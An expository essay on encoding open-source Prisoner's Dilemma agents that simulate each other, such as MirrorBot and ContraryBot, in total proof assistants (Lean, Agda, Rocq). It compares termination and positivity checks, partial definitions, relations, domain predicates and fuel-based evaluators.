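# Modelling agents that simulate each other without end in proof assistants that require every function to halt

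## Programs that run each other, and languages in which every program must halt

Game theorists sometimes study games in which players submit computer programs that choose their moves for them. Each program receives its opponent's source code as input, so its move can depend on what the opponent would do. Researchers use these games to model AI systems, smart contracts and institutions whose rules are open to inspection. A program can find out what its opponent would do by running it, but if the opponent works the same way, each run starts another run inside itself, and neither program ever returns a move.

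Proof assistants are programming languages in which people write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. The best known are Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda and Lean. All three accept a function into a proof only if it returns a value on every input, and a language with this rule is called total. Two programs that simulate each other forever break the rule, so proving theorems about them requires encoding them indirectly. There are several ways to do this, and they sometimes give the pair different behaviour.

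### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs below in its experiments, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

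D scores one point more than C whatever the opponent does. It scores 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Two players who pick their moves directly therefore both defect and get 0 each, although both would prefer the 2 each they would get by cooperating. They play only once, so neither can threaten to punish the other in a later round.

Source code changes this, because a program can make its cooperation conditional on the opponent's code. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore suggested that players modelled as computing machines might exchange numerical codes of their programs before play. McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz (2004) named this situation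 program equilibrium. But the method is very brittle. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. One extra space in the text can cause the same failure, as the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*.

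A program that runs its opponent avoids the problem because it responds to what the opponent does, not to how its code is written. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that simulation has a practical advantage over searching for a proof of the opponent's move, since it still works when the opponent is something like a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call simulation a natural-seeming strategy but reject it because two such agents produce an infinite regress.

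### Four test programs

A match is one run of a program with its opponent's program as input. In the match `run(p, q)`, `p` chooses a move against `q`. A game between `p` and `q` consists of two matches, `run(p, q)` and `run(q, p)`, and the two moves determine the payoffs. Four short programs are enough to show the difficulties. The last one uses `opposite`, which turns C into D and D into C.

```
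CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

DefectBot(opponent):
    return D

MirrorBot(opponent):
    return run(opponent, MirrorBot)

ContraryBot(opponent):
    return opposite(run(opponent, ContraryBot))
```

CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore their input. MirrorBot copies the move the opponent makes against it, and Duclaux and colleagues use it as a probe inside one of their larger agents. ContraryBot plays the opposite of the move the opponent makes against it. The most similar agent in Duclaux and colleagues' collection is DBot, which also plays the opposite of a simulated move but simulates the opponent against DefectBot rather than against itself.

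MirrorBot and ContraryBot can both mention themselves because a program can build a complete copy of its own source code. It contains a template of its own text with a hole in it, and fills the hole with a quoted copy of the template. Programmers call this a quine. *Löb's Theorem* (2016), a paper by Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein on self-reference in Agda, gives a two-line example in Python. MirrorBot can therefore pass its own code to the opponent without outside help.

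Against CooperateBot, MirrorBot finishes quickly:

```
run(MirrorBot, CooperateBot)
  = run(CooperateBot, MirrorBot)
  = C
```

The only nested run ends at once because CooperateBot never reads its input. In the other match of the game, CooperateBot also plays C, so both sides get 2. Against DefectBot, the same steps result in both sides playing D and getting 0. ContraryBot beats CooperateBot 3 to −1 and loses to DefectBot −1 to 3.

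Now give MirrorBot a copy of itself:

```
run(MirrorBot, MirrorBot)
  = run(MirrorBot, MirrorBot)
  = run(MirrorBot, MirrorBot)
  = ...
```

Each line repeats the previous call, so the run never returns a move. Because the other match of the game is the same run, the game has no outcome on either side.

Nested simulations can still halt. EBot, the larger agent in which Duclaux and colleagues use MirrorBot as a probe, starts up to three simulations. It defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or MirrorBot, and defects if not. When EBot meets EBot, the simulated copy defects against DefectBot, and also against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot. Against MirrorBot, the simulated copy runs MirrorBot against CooperateBot, gets C, and cooperates. Both EBots therefore play C after three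 levels of simulation. The match halts because every chain of runs ends at a program that ignores its input. A match between two MirrorBots has no such program. This is easy to see for one-line agents, but Turing's halting problem means that no general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether their match halts.

One can also treat the programs as equations instead of running them. Let *x* be the move that MirrorBot makes against itself. Its code requires only that *x* = *x*, which holds for both C and D. For ContraryBot against itself, the equation is *x* = opposite(*x*), which neither move satisfies. MirrorBot against ContraryBot has no solution either, because if *x* is MirrorBot's move and *y* is ContraryBot's, then *x* = *y* and *y* = opposite(*x*). In 2011, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge looked for such self-consistent solutions, or fixed points. LaVictoire and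 colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the method does not amount to an algorithm. When run, all three pairs go on for ever, so running them does not reveal which have two solutions and which have none.

### Why a loop would prove everything

Proof assistants rest on the Curry-Howard correspondence between logic and programming. In programming, a type is a kind of value. For example, `Nat` is the type of natural numbers, and `Move` is the type whose only elements are C and D. Under the correspondence, each mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is a program that produces an element of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A false statement is a type with no elements, written here as `Empty`. The computer checks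 a proof by checking that the program has the claimed type.

*Löb's Theorem* states that, under the correspondence, a proof is a *terminating* program of the right type. The termination requirement is easy to miss, and here is what happens without it.

```
f : Nat → Empty
f(x) = f(x)
```

The first line declares that `f` takes a number and returns an element of `Empty`. To check the second line, the computer assumes that `f` has this type, as it must for any function that calls itself, and tests whether the right-hand side has type `Empty`. It does, because it is a call to `f`, so the definition passes if only types are checked. But then `f(0)` is an element of `Empty`, and therefore a proof of a false statement, from which every other statement follows. The second line would also have passed if `f` had been declared with type `Nat → A`, for any statement A, so any statement could be proved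 directly, without using `Empty`.

An equivalent argument uses a general fixpoint operator, which many programming languages provide for writing loops. It has type `(A → A) → A`, so it takes a function from A to A and returns an element of A. Read as logic, this type means that A is true whenever "if A then A" is true. Since "if A then A" is always true, every proposition would be true. *Löb's Theorem* notes that such an operator is well known to be inconsistent.

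MirrorBot against MirrorBot has the same form as `f(x) = f(x)`, except that its type is `Move`, which has elements. A loop can still produce a contradiction at such a type. Suppose a proof assistant accepted ContraryBot's match against itself as an ordinary element *x* of `Move`. Every element of `Move` is C or D, and the definition lets us replace *x* with opposite(*x*) anywhere. In either case we can prove that C = D, which is false, so the loop has again produced a proof of a falsehood. MirrorBot's equation, *x* = *x*, does not lead to a contradiction, but it gives no reason to prefer one move to the other.

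Duclaux and colleagues checked their results on program games with about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which language models wrote. They argue that the origin of a proof does not matter, because Lean's kernel, which does the final checking, verifies every theorem. That argument depends on the kernel rejecting looping definitions like `f`.

ContraryBot also shows that the problem cannot be solved by allowing only agents that halt and writing `run` in the same language as the agents. Suppose a language contains `run` for all its own programs, can handle source code as data, and has only programs that halt. Then ContraryBot can be written in it, and `run(ContraryBot, ContraryBot)` must halt with a move that is its own opposite, which is impossible. *Löb's Theorem* uses logic to reach the related conclusion that a total language in which Löb's theorem holds cannot contain an interpreter for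 itself. This conclusion depends on how the language represents its own types. Brown and Palsberg built a self-interpreter for a language called Fω in 2016, and *Löb's Theorem* attributes this apparent exception to the lack of a separate syntax for types in their construction.

The usual response is to represent agents as data inside the proof assistant and use a separate evaluator, outside the agents' language, to work out what they do. Duclaux and colleagues represent each agent as a tree of symbols of a Lean type called `Prog`, in which one kind of node means "simulate". The evaluator must still satisfy Lean's requirement that every function halt.

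### The loops that a total language allows

Total languages let a function call itself if it meets a condition. In the simplest version, structural recursion, a function may call itself only on a piece of the input it has just taken apart. The standard example is the natural numbers, each of which is either 0 or one more than a smaller number, so a function can treat the two cases separately. The following Lean function applies `opposite` to a move `n` times.

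```
def flips : Nat → Move → Move
  | 0,     m => m
  | n + 1, m => opposite (flips n m)
```

With input 0, `flips` returns the move unchanged. With input `n + 1`, it calls itself on `n`, which is the input with one layer removed, and flips the result. So `flips 3 C` becomes `opposite (flips 2 C)`, then `opposite (opposite (flips 1 C))`, and after one more step the count reaches 0 and the answer is D. The function must halt because a number has finitely many layers and each call removes one. Lean can confirm this from the text of the definition, without running the function. The same rule works for lists, trees and any other data built from smaller pieces in finitely many steps.

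The function `f` fails the test because it calls itself on `x`, its whole input. An evaluator for MirrorBot also fails. To compute `run(MirrorBot, opponent)`, it must compute `run(opponent, MirrorBot)`, which swaps the two programs without making either smaller. The opponent is supplied from outside, so it is not a piece of MirrorBot and may be far larger. Duclaux and colleagues make the same observation about their own evaluator, where nested simulation makes termination "non-structural".

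Outside proof assistants, there are several ways to handle programs that do not halt. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome of a game undefined when the programs do not halt against each other. Duclaux and colleagues restrict their theory to sets of programs in which every member halts against every member, including itself, which excludes MirrorBot. A tournament that Filan entered disqualified programs that ran too long.

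A total function from pairs of programs to results must return a result even for two MirrorBots, whose match has no outcome. If it returns C, they count as cooperators and earn 2 each. If it returns D, they earn 0 each with the same source code. If it returns a third value meaning "no move", the payoff table has no row for it.

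## What the proof checker rejects, and how to avoid asking it

Proof assistants check that functions halt. They also check recursive types, whose definitions mention the type itself, for a property called strict positivity. The most direct model of agents that run each other fails both checks. Representing agents as text satisfies the positivity check, but the evaluator that runs the text still fails the termination check. To prove theorems about such agents, one can then relax the termination check or describe the matches without defining an ordinary function from pairs of programs to moves.

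### An evaluator with nothing that shrinks

A very small language is enough for the four test programs. In lightly simplified Lean, its programs are:

```
inductive Prog where
  | always   : Move → Prog
  | mirror   : Prog
  | contrary : Prog
```

The program `always C` is CooperateBot and `always D` is DefectBot. The evaluator would be:

```
def run : Prog → Prog → Move
  | always m, q => m
  | mirror,   q => run q mirror
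  | contrary, q => opposite (run q contrary)
```

This definition is not structurally recursive, because its recursive calls only swap the two programs. According to the *Termination Checking* page of Agda's documentation, Agda also accepts a function if at each recursive call either the first argument shrinks, or it stays the same and the second shrinks. The *Recursive Definitions* chapter of Lean's reference manual describes a more general method, well-founded recursion, in which the programmer names a quantity and proves that it falls at every recursive call. One of the chapter's examples counts down from `n` by subtracting 1 instead of pattern matching on `n`. Lean does not recognise this as structural recursion, but accepts the function given a proof that `n - 1` is less than `n`.

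So the checker sometimes rejects a function only because we haven't supplied a quantity that decreases with each call. For `run`, no such quantity exists. MirrorBot's match against itself calls the same match again, so the quantity would have to be smaller than itself. MirrorBot against ContraryBot calls ContraryBot against MirrorBot, which calls MirrorBot against ContraryBot again, so each match's quantity would have to be smaller than the other's.

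The danger of contradiction is one reason for the termination rule. Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, gives another. A type in these languages can contain a computation, and the checker has to carry it out to compare types. We can adapt an example from the Agda Wiki to our agents by defining a type that equals `Nat` if MirrorBot cooperates with itself and `Move` if it defects. To check whether 5 belongs to this type, the proof assistant has to work out what MirrorBot plays against itself, so the type checker never finishes.

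### An agent type that loops without recursion

We could try to do without an evaluator by making each agent a function. An agent would take another agent as input and return a move, and running an opponent would simply mean applying it. As an equation, this type is `Agent := Agent → Move`. Proof assistants need a constructor, here called `agent`, to wrap each function:

```
inductive Agent where
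  | agent : (Agent → Move) → Agent
```

Agda, Rocq and Lean all reject this definition. A constructor of `Agent` may take an agent or a function that returns agents as an argument, but not a function that takes agents as input. `Agent → Move` breaks this rule because `Agent` is to the left of the arrow. Rocq reports the error "Non strictly positive occurrence", and its manual states that the condition ensures soundness. Agda's *Data Types* explains that Agda rejects such types because they admit non-terminating functions.

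It is not obvious why the type alone should cause a loop. Suppose a proof assistant accepted it, and consider these three definitions.

```
apply : Agent → Agent → Move
apply (agent f) y = f y

test : Agent → Move
test x = opposite (apply x x)

SelfTestBot : Agent
SelfTestBot = agent test
```

The first one unwraps an agent and applies the function inside to an opponent. The function `test` takes an agent, runs it against itself, and returns the opposite move. SelfTestBot is `test` wrapped as an agent. None of the three definitions mentions itself, so the termination checker has no recursive call to object to. Now run SelfTestBot against itself:

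```
apply SelfTestBot SelfTestBot
  = test SelfTestBot
  = opposite (apply SelfTestBot SelfTestBot)
  = opposite (opposite (apply SelfTestBot SelfTestBot))
  = ...
```

The first step unwraps SelfTestBot, and the second replaces `test` with its definition. The original expression then reappears inside `opposite`, so the run never ends. SelfTestBot runs its opponent against a copy of that opponent, whereas ContraryBot runs its opponent against ContraryBot. When each bot faces a copy of itself, this difference disappears, and both give the contradictory equation *x* = opposite(*x*). Without `opposite`, the same construction gives MirrorBot's loop.

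Agda's documentation gives a shorter version of the argument, using the empty type in place of `Move`. With the positivity check off, two non-recursive definitions are enough to construct an element of the empty type, and therefore to prove anything.

A counting argument shows the same problem. The constructor `agent` would provide a different agent for every function from agents to moves. Cantor proved that there are more functions from any set to a two-element set than there are elements in the set, so no set of agents could be large enough. His proof uses the same function as SelfTestBot. For every agent `x`, the move `test x` differs from the move `x` makes against itself, so `test` cannot be the behaviour of any agent.

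Hiding the arrow behind another name does not make the type safe. Agda lets users postulate a new type constructor and operations that convert ordinary functions into it and back, then declare it strictly positive with a pragma (a compiler instruction). Agda's *Positivity Checking* shows that this combination also makes the empty type inhabited, even though each postulate may look harmless. Agda forbids the pragma in its safe mode. In a type such as `Agent := (Agent → Move) → Move`, an agent receives a rule for judging agents, and `Agent` stands to the left of two arrows. *Why must inductive types be strictly positive?* notes that the harm in allowing such types is not immediately apparent, but the three proof assistants reject them anyway. They do accept guarded versions of the agent type, in which an agent sees only an earlier stage of its opponent.

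### Agents as text

The usual way to avoid the circular type is to give each agent the opponent's source code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write their agents as Python functions whose input is a string. An agent then has the type `Text → Move`, and `Text` can be defined without mentioning agents.

The type `Prog` does the same job inside a proof assistant. It passes the positivity check because none of its constructors takes a function on programs. Each program is finite because, according to the Rocq manual, a value of an inductive type can nest only finitely many constructors. Cantor's argument still shows that some functions from `Prog` to `Move` are not the behaviour of any program in the language, but this causes no contradiction because the definition of `Prog` doesn't require them to be.

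Agents that simulate their opponents still need the evaluator `run`, so the termination problem returns. Agents that only read their opponents avoid it. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, is one example. We can add it to the language as a constructor `twin`, with this line in the evaluator:

```
  | twin, q => if q = twin then C else D
```

This agent only compares two finite pieces of data and makes no recursive call. It would be hard to write if agents were functions, because a program cannot in general test whether two functions are equal.

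Agents that read text can also tell apart opponents that behave alike. Suppose the language has another constructor, `negate p`, which plays the opposite of `p`. Then `negate (always D)` cooperates with everyone, just as `always C` does, but an agent that cooperates only when its opponent's text is `always C` will defect against it. If agents were functions in Lean, every agent would have to make the same move against both, because Lean treats two functions as equal if they return the same result on every input.

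The choice of representation is therefore an assumption about what agents can see. Treating agents as functions assumes that only an opponent's behaviour matters, while the text version also lets agents respond to how the opponent is written. Some agents need the source code, such as those Critch and colleagues study, which search for mathematical proofs about it.

Representing agents as program text also ties the model to one programming language. Critch and colleagues criticise Tennenholtz for inventing a language for his agents, because his results do not immediately apply to agents written in another. They state their own theorems for arbitrary Turing machines. A formalization that begins with a type like `Prog` has the same limitation unless its author separately proves that the results carry over to other languages.

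### Switching the check off

All three proof assistants let users bypass the termination check for a definition like `run`. They differ in what the user can prove afterwards and in whether the proofs can still be trusted.

In Agda, the pragma `TERMINATING` switches off the termination check for a definition and makes Agda treat the function as terminating. Agda's documentation includes the example `a = a`, where `a` has type `A`. If `A` is the empty type, this definition proves a false statement. Agda does not allow the pragma in safe mode. A second pragma, `NON_TERMINATING`, also stops Agda from unfolding the function during type checking, so the type checker cannot loop on it. Agda still accepts the function at its declared type, so a loop of type `Empty` is still a contradiction. If we mark `run` with this pragma, Agda no longer unfolds it, so we cannot prove by computation even that CooperateBot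 cooperates.

Rocq calls its termination test guard checking. *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (SimonBoulier, 2019), a change merged when Rocq was still called Coq, added commands that turn guard checking and positivity checking on and off. With guard checking off, Rocq accepts a looping definition and the contradiction that follows from it. The change also improved the output of `Print Assumptions`, which lists the unproved assumptions a theorem depends on. This list is worth checking before relying on a theorem about `run`.

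Lean's `partial` keyword keeps the logic consistent. The kernel checks that the body of the function would have the right type if recursion were allowed, then discards the body and keeps only the function's name and type. Lean also requires a proof that the return type has at least one element, which rules out a function from `Nat` to `Empty`. Lean accepts `partial def run` because `Move` has two elements. We can compile it and use it to hold a tournament, but a match between two MirrorBots will run until someone stops it.

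We can prove very little about the result. Lean's manual gives the example of a `partial` function that finds the next prime number. Lean can prove that two other functions are equal if both call it in the same way, because the proof doesn't depend on how it is defined. Similarly, we can prove that MirrorBot's move against itself is either C or D, since every element of `Move` is one or the other. We cannot prove which, or that `run (always C) q` equals C, because that equation was in the discarded body. Losing these equations also prevents ContraryBot from causing a contradiction. Its match against itself has some move as its value, but the logic doesn't require that move to be its own opposite.

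Lean also has an `unsafe` keyword, which removes the requirement on the return type. Unsafe definitions cannot affect proofs, because only other unsafe definitions may refer to them, and Lean does not allow unsafe theorems.

### Partial fixpoints in Lean

A newer Lean feature, `partial_fixpoint`, keeps the equations. *F91 in Lean* (Breitner, 2025) dates it to version 4.17.0, released in March 2025. The user writes `partial_fixpoint` after a recursive definition, and Lean tries to prove that at least one function satisfies the definition's equations. If it succeeds, the user can use those equations in proofs without showing that the function terminates.

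A function can qualify in two ways. According to Lean's *Partial Fixpoint Recursion*, one that returns ordinary values must be tail-recursive, meaning it returns the result of each recursive call unchanged. MirrorBot's line in the evaluator, `run q mirror`, meets this condition, but ContraryBot's line applies `opposite` to the result, so Lean rejects the whole evaluator. If we delete ContraryBot from the language, Lean accepts the evaluator. The only condition on MirrorBot's move against itself is then *x* = *x*, so Lean doesn't determine whether it is C or D. In the manual's example, the result of a search that never succeeds could likewise be 42 or any other number.

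Here Lean's rule gives the mathematically correct result, since *x* = opposite(*x*) has no solution in `Move`. But the rule depends on how the function is written, and we can write ContraryBot's behaviour differently. The following evaluator records whether to reverse the final move, instead of reversing each result as it returns.

```
def run' : Bool → Prog → Prog → Move
  | rev, always m, q => if rev then opposite m else m
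  | rev, mirror,   q => run' rev q mirror
  | rev, contrary, q => run' (not rev) q contrary
```

With `rev` set to false, `run'` returns the same move as `run` in every match that halts. All its recursive calls are tail calls, so it meets Lean's condition. Let *x* be the value of ContraryBot's match against itself with `rev` set to false, and *y* the value with `rev` set to true. The equations now require only that *x* = *y*, so both could be C or both could be D. Programmers routinely make this kind of change to save memory. Here it lets Lean accept the definition, but leaves the move in this match unspecified.

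The other way to qualify is to return an `Option Move`, which is either `some m`, for a move `m`, or `none`.

```
def run : Prog → Prog → Option Move
  | always m, q => some m
  | mirror,   q => run q mirror
  | contrary, q => opposite <$> run q contrary
partial_fixpoint
```

The symbol `<$>` applies `opposite` to a move and leaves `none` unchanged. This version can include ContraryBot because `none` satisfies its equation. Every endless match among these programs has the value `none`.

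Lean also generates a theorem that lets us prove this. To show that every move the function returns has some property, we may assume that the results of recursive calls have it, then prove it for one unfolding of the definition. Let the property be "this move did not come from MirrorBot against itself". MirrorBot's match against itself unfolds to a recursive call to the same match. By assumption, no move returned by that call comes from MirrorBot against itself, so the call returns no move. The match therefore returns no move either, so its value is `none`. The same argument works for ContraryBot.

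The value `none` exists only in the logic. Lean compiles the function as the user wrote it, so for two MirrorBots the compiled program keeps running and never prints `none`. For the same reason, an agent cannot use the value. An agent that simulates its opponent and defects if the result is `none` would have to detect that a run will never end. Lean rejects any definition that checks whether the result of a recursive call is `none`, including harmless ones that return `none` again in that case.

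### Describing matches with a relation

We can also leave out the evaluator and define what it means for `p` to play a given move against `q`.

```
inductive Plays : Prog → Prog → Move → Prop
  | always   : Plays (always m) q m
  | mirror   : Plays q mirror a → Plays mirror q a
  | contrary : Plays q contrary a → Plays contrary q (opposite a)
```

`Plays p q a` is the statement that `p` plays `a` against `q`, and `Prop` is Lean's type of statements. Each line is a rule for proving such statements. By the second rule, for example, MirrorBot plays `a` against `q` if `q` plays `a` against MirrorBot. A proof built from these rules is called a derivation. To prove that MirrorBot cooperates with CooperateBot, we use the first rule to show that CooperateBot plays C against MirrorBot, and then apply the second. Nothing here calls itself, so there is no termination check to pass, and the definition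 passes the positivity check.

Suppose we have a derivation that MirrorBot plays `a` against itself. Only the `mirror` rule can produce that conclusion, so the derivation must contain a smaller derivation of the same statement, which must contain a smaller one, and so on without end. Derivations are finite, so no such derivation exists. The same argument applies to ContraryBot against itself, except that each smaller derivation has the opposite move from the one containing it. We can therefore prove that neither match has a move, without assuming anything about C and D.

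Positivity limits which agents the rules can describe. For example, the rule for an agent that defects if its opponent's run against it never returns a move would begin with "if there is no `b` such that `Plays q p b`". Proof assistants reject this rule because they represent "not A" as a function from A to the empty type, which puts `Plays` to the left of an arrow. We can get around this by first defining `Plays` for ordinary programs, then defining a second relation for an agent whose rule refers to `Plays`. The proof assistant accepts both definitions, but in a language whose halting problem is undecidable, no program could carry out the agent's rule, so nobody could submit the agent to a tournament. Knapp (2020) proves a general fact of this kind in *Partial Functions and Recursion in Univalent Type Theory*, showing that some partial functions definable in a constructive type theory cannot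 be computed.

The relation also does not distinguish between reasons for a missing result. Suppose a program `broken` uses an instruction that does not exist. No rule covers that instruction, so there is no derivation of `Plays broken q a`, just as there is none for two MirrorBots. The first run stops with an error and the second goes on for ever, but all we can prove about either is that it has no move. Likewise, if we forget to write the rule for ContraryBot, it appears to have no move even against CooperateBot, and the proof assistant gives no warning.

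To separate these cases, we need a second definition that describes endless runs directly. Lean supports predicates for infinite behaviour, and its manual mentions non-terminating programs as a use for them. One example in the manual defines when an infinite sequence, with each element related to the next, starts at a given point. We can apply this to matches by relating each match to the one it starts. To prove that such a sequence starts at MirrorBot against ContraryBot, we only need a set of matches that includes this one and in which every match starts another in the set. The two matches of that game form such a set. A match with `broken` as the first player starts no other match, so it is stuck rather than endless.

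### Running only the matches that halt

A domain predicate lets us keep an evaluator that returns plain moves. We treat the partial function as a total function on the inputs where it is defined, which for our programs are the matches that halt. Capretta describes this as the most popular way to represent partial functions, and credits the version with inductively defined domains to his work with Bove and, independently, to Dubois and Donzeau-Gouge.

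```
inductive Halts : Prog → Prog → Type
  | always   : Halts (always m) q
  | mirror   : Halts q mirror → Halts mirror q
  | contrary : Halts q contrary → Halts contrary q
```

The rules for halting follow the evaluator's recursive calls. For example, MirrorBot's match against `q` halts if the match it starts, `q` against MirrorBot, halts. The evaluator then takes a proof that the match halts as its third input.

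```
def run : (p q : Prog) → Halts p q → Move
  | always m, q, always     => m
  | mirror,   q, mirror h   => run q mirror h
  | contrary, q, contrary h => opposite (run q contrary h)
```

The evaluator uses structural recursion on the proof. In the second line, it receives the proof `mirror h` and passes the smaller proof `h` to the recursive call. Every recursive call removes one layer, so the evaluator must stop. For MirrorBot against CooperateBot, the proof has two layers, and the evaluator makes one recursive call before it returns C. Lean internally handles well-founded recursion in a similar way, by turning the function into a recursion over proofs that its calls end. Well-founded recursion requires the programmer to supply a proof that covers every input, which doesn't exist for `run`, whereas `Halts` requires a proof only for the match being evaluated.

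Capretta also requires that the result not depend on which proof the caller supplies. Our predicate satisfies this condition because only one rule applies to each pair of programs, so a match never has two different proofs of halting.

Agents that choose their next simulation based on an earlier result make the predicate more complicated. EBot first checks whether its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and runs further simulations only if the opponent does not. Whether EBot's match halts can therefore depend on the move that the first simulation returned, so EBot's rule has to mention that move. We can write the rule using `Plays`, or define the predicate and the evaluator together so that each can refer to the other, which Agda permits.

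Capretta identifies two defects in this approach. First, in a single type that contains all partial functions from A to B, each element must carry its own domain predicate, and some type theories have difficulty forming such a type. Second, the evaluator cannot represent a run that does not end, which matters more for agents that simulate each other. There is no proof of `Halts mirror mirror`, so we can never give `run` the third input it needs for two MirrorBots. We can still prove that the match does not halt, as with the relation, but we have no expression for its result to look up in a payoff table.

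The predicate also requires someone to prove that a match ends before the evaluator will start, whereas in an ordinary tournament the organiser runs the match to find out. For the programs in `Prog` this is easy, because a proof is a list of the simulations that will take place. In a language as powerful as Python, no general method can decide whether such a proof exists. An organiser who receives programs from strangers could search for a proof, but the search might never end unless the organiser limits its depth, as an evaluator with fuel does.

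## Fuel: a limit on how deep the simulation may go

An evaluator with fuel takes a natural number as an extra input and passes a smaller number to every run it starts. The number must eventually reach zero, so proof assistants accept the evaluator for every pair of programs, including two MirrorBots. Its author has to decide whether it returns a move at zero or a special value meaning "no answer".

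Fuel is also common outside game theory. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a Lean type checker written in Lean. Some Lean terms would make such a checker run forever, so it counts nested calls and stops with an error when it runs out of fuel.

### Returning no answer

For our small language, the evaluator is:

```
def eval : Nat → Prog → Prog → Option Move
  | 0,     _,        _ => none
  | _ + 1, always m, _ => some m
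  | n + 1, mirror,   q => eval n q mirror
  | n + 1, contrary, q => opposite <$> eval n q contrary
```

`eval n p q` is the move that `p` makes against `q` with `n` units of fuel, or `none` if the fuel runs out. The recursive calls still swap the two programs, but each call also reduces `n` by one, so Lean accepts the definition as structural recursion on `n`, just as it accepted `flips`.

MirrorBot needs two units of fuel against CooperateBot:

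```
eval 2 mirror (always C)
  = eval 1 (always C) mirror
  = some C
```

With one unit, the nested run starts with no fuel and returns `none`, so MirrorBot has nothing to copy. Lean can do these calculations itself, so we can prove that MirrorBot cooperates here by having Lean run the match. Two units are enough for every halting match between our four test programs.

A match between two MirrorBots returns `none` for any amount of fuel. With zero units, the first line of the definition returns `none`. With `n + 1` units, the match returns whatever it returns with `n` units, which is `none` by induction. The same argument works for the other two endless pairs.

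If a nested run returns `none`, the program that started it must also return `none`, and so must every caller above it. Leroy (2010), in *Mechanized semantics*, writes an evaluator of this kind in Coq for a small language with loops. He combines steps with an operator that passes each step's result to the next, or returns "no answer" for the whole computation if a step has no result. The rule applies even to an agent that runs its opponent, ignores the result and plays C. If the simulation runs out of fuel, this agent must return `none`, because without a fuel limit it would have to wait for the simulation to finish before playing.

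In the relational encoding, a program with an invalid instruction looked the same as a program that runs for ever. An evaluator can return a different value for each. *From F to DOT* (2015), which uses fuel to prove properties of type systems, has separate results for a timeout, an error and an ordinary value. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) does the same with nested options, where `None` is a timeout, `Some None` is an error, and `Some (Some v)` is the value `v`. If we added these three results to `eval`, the program `broken` would return an error with any positive amount of fuel, while two MirrorBots would always time out.

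A single timeout still doesn't show that a match never ends, because the match might only need more fuel. For example, EBot, which runs up to three simulations, returns `none` against itself with zero to three units of fuel and C with four. To show that a match never ends, we have to prove that it returns `none` for every amount of fuel `n`.

### More fuel never changes an answer

If `eval` returns a move with some amount of fuel, it returns the same move with any larger amount. This property is called monotonicity. Formally, if `eval n p q = some a` and `n ≤ m`, then `eval m p q = some a`.

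The proof is by induction on `n`, for all pairs of programs at once. If `n` is 0, there is nothing to prove, because `eval` never returns a move. Otherwise, assume that the claim holds for `n`, and suppose that `eval (n + 1) p q` returns the move `a`. The larger amount of fuel has the form `m + 1`, where `m` is at least `n`. There are three cases:

- If `p` is a constant program, it plays its fixed move with either amount.
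- If `p` is MirrorBot, it copied `a` from `eval n q mirror`. By assumption, `eval m q mirror` returns the same move, so MirrorBot copies the same move again.
- If `p` is ContraryBot, the argument is the same, except that it reverses the move.

We need the assumption for all pairs because the nested run swaps the programs. *Mechanizing Choreographic Programs and Hoare Logic with State Transformers* (2026) has an example in Lean, for programs that describe how several parties exchange messages. It proves that a result obtained with `n` units of fuel is also the result with `n + 1`, and repeating this step extends the claim to any larger amount of fuel.

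Monotonicity also implies that two amounts of fuel cannot give different moves. Suppose `eval` returns `a` with 10 units and `b` with 25. By monotonicity, it also returns `a` with 25, so `a` and `b` are the same move. We can therefore define `p` as playing `a` against `q` if `eval` returns `a` with some amount of fuel, and `p` will have at most one move in each match.

This definition agrees with the relation `Plays` from the previous section. Each layer of a derivation corresponds to one unit of fuel, so a derivation with five layers gives a run that needs five units, and vice versa. For an agent like EBot, a layer can contain several smaller derivations that need different amounts of fuel, and monotonicity lets us give all of them the largest amount. *An Evaluation Function for Imp*, a chapter of the online Coq textbook *Software Foundations*, proves the corresponding result for a small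 imperative language. It then uses the evaluator to show that the relation never gives two results for the same program.

We might also want a single function that gives the final result of every match, with `none` for the endless ones. Leroy proves that such a function exists for his language, because for each program and starting state, the evaluator's result stops changing once there is enough fuel. The proof needs two extra axioms. The law of excluded middle makes every statement either true or false, and an axiom of description turns a proof that exactly one result exists into a function that returns it. Coq's own logic is constructive, so a proof without these axioms would amount to a program that solves the halting problem. With the axioms, we can reason about the function but not run it. Our four programs avoid this difficulty, because any match without an answer after two units of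 fuel is endless.

### The evaluator of Duclaux and colleagues

Duclaux and colleagues define outcomes this way in their Lean formalization, which needed explicit fuel because of nested simulation. Their evaluator is a relation, `EvalGraph n me opp p a`, which means that the program `p` plays `a` with fuel `n` in the match of `me` against `opp`. The program `p` can be part of a larger program, such as one branch of EBot. The evaluator tracks `me` and `opp` separately from `p` because that branch may contain an instruction to simulate one of them.

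As with `eval`, a program plays a move if evaluating it with some amount of fuel returns that move. The move is unique because the evaluator is deterministic and monotone. Duclaux and colleagues state the outcomes in their table of twelve programs for all sufficiently large fuel. In a monotone evaluator, this is equivalent to each move being returned with some amount of fuel. The two matches of a game may need different amounts, but the larger works for both, and the largest amount needed by any match in the table works for the whole table. A sufficient amount always exists because their theory leaves out programs with endless matches.

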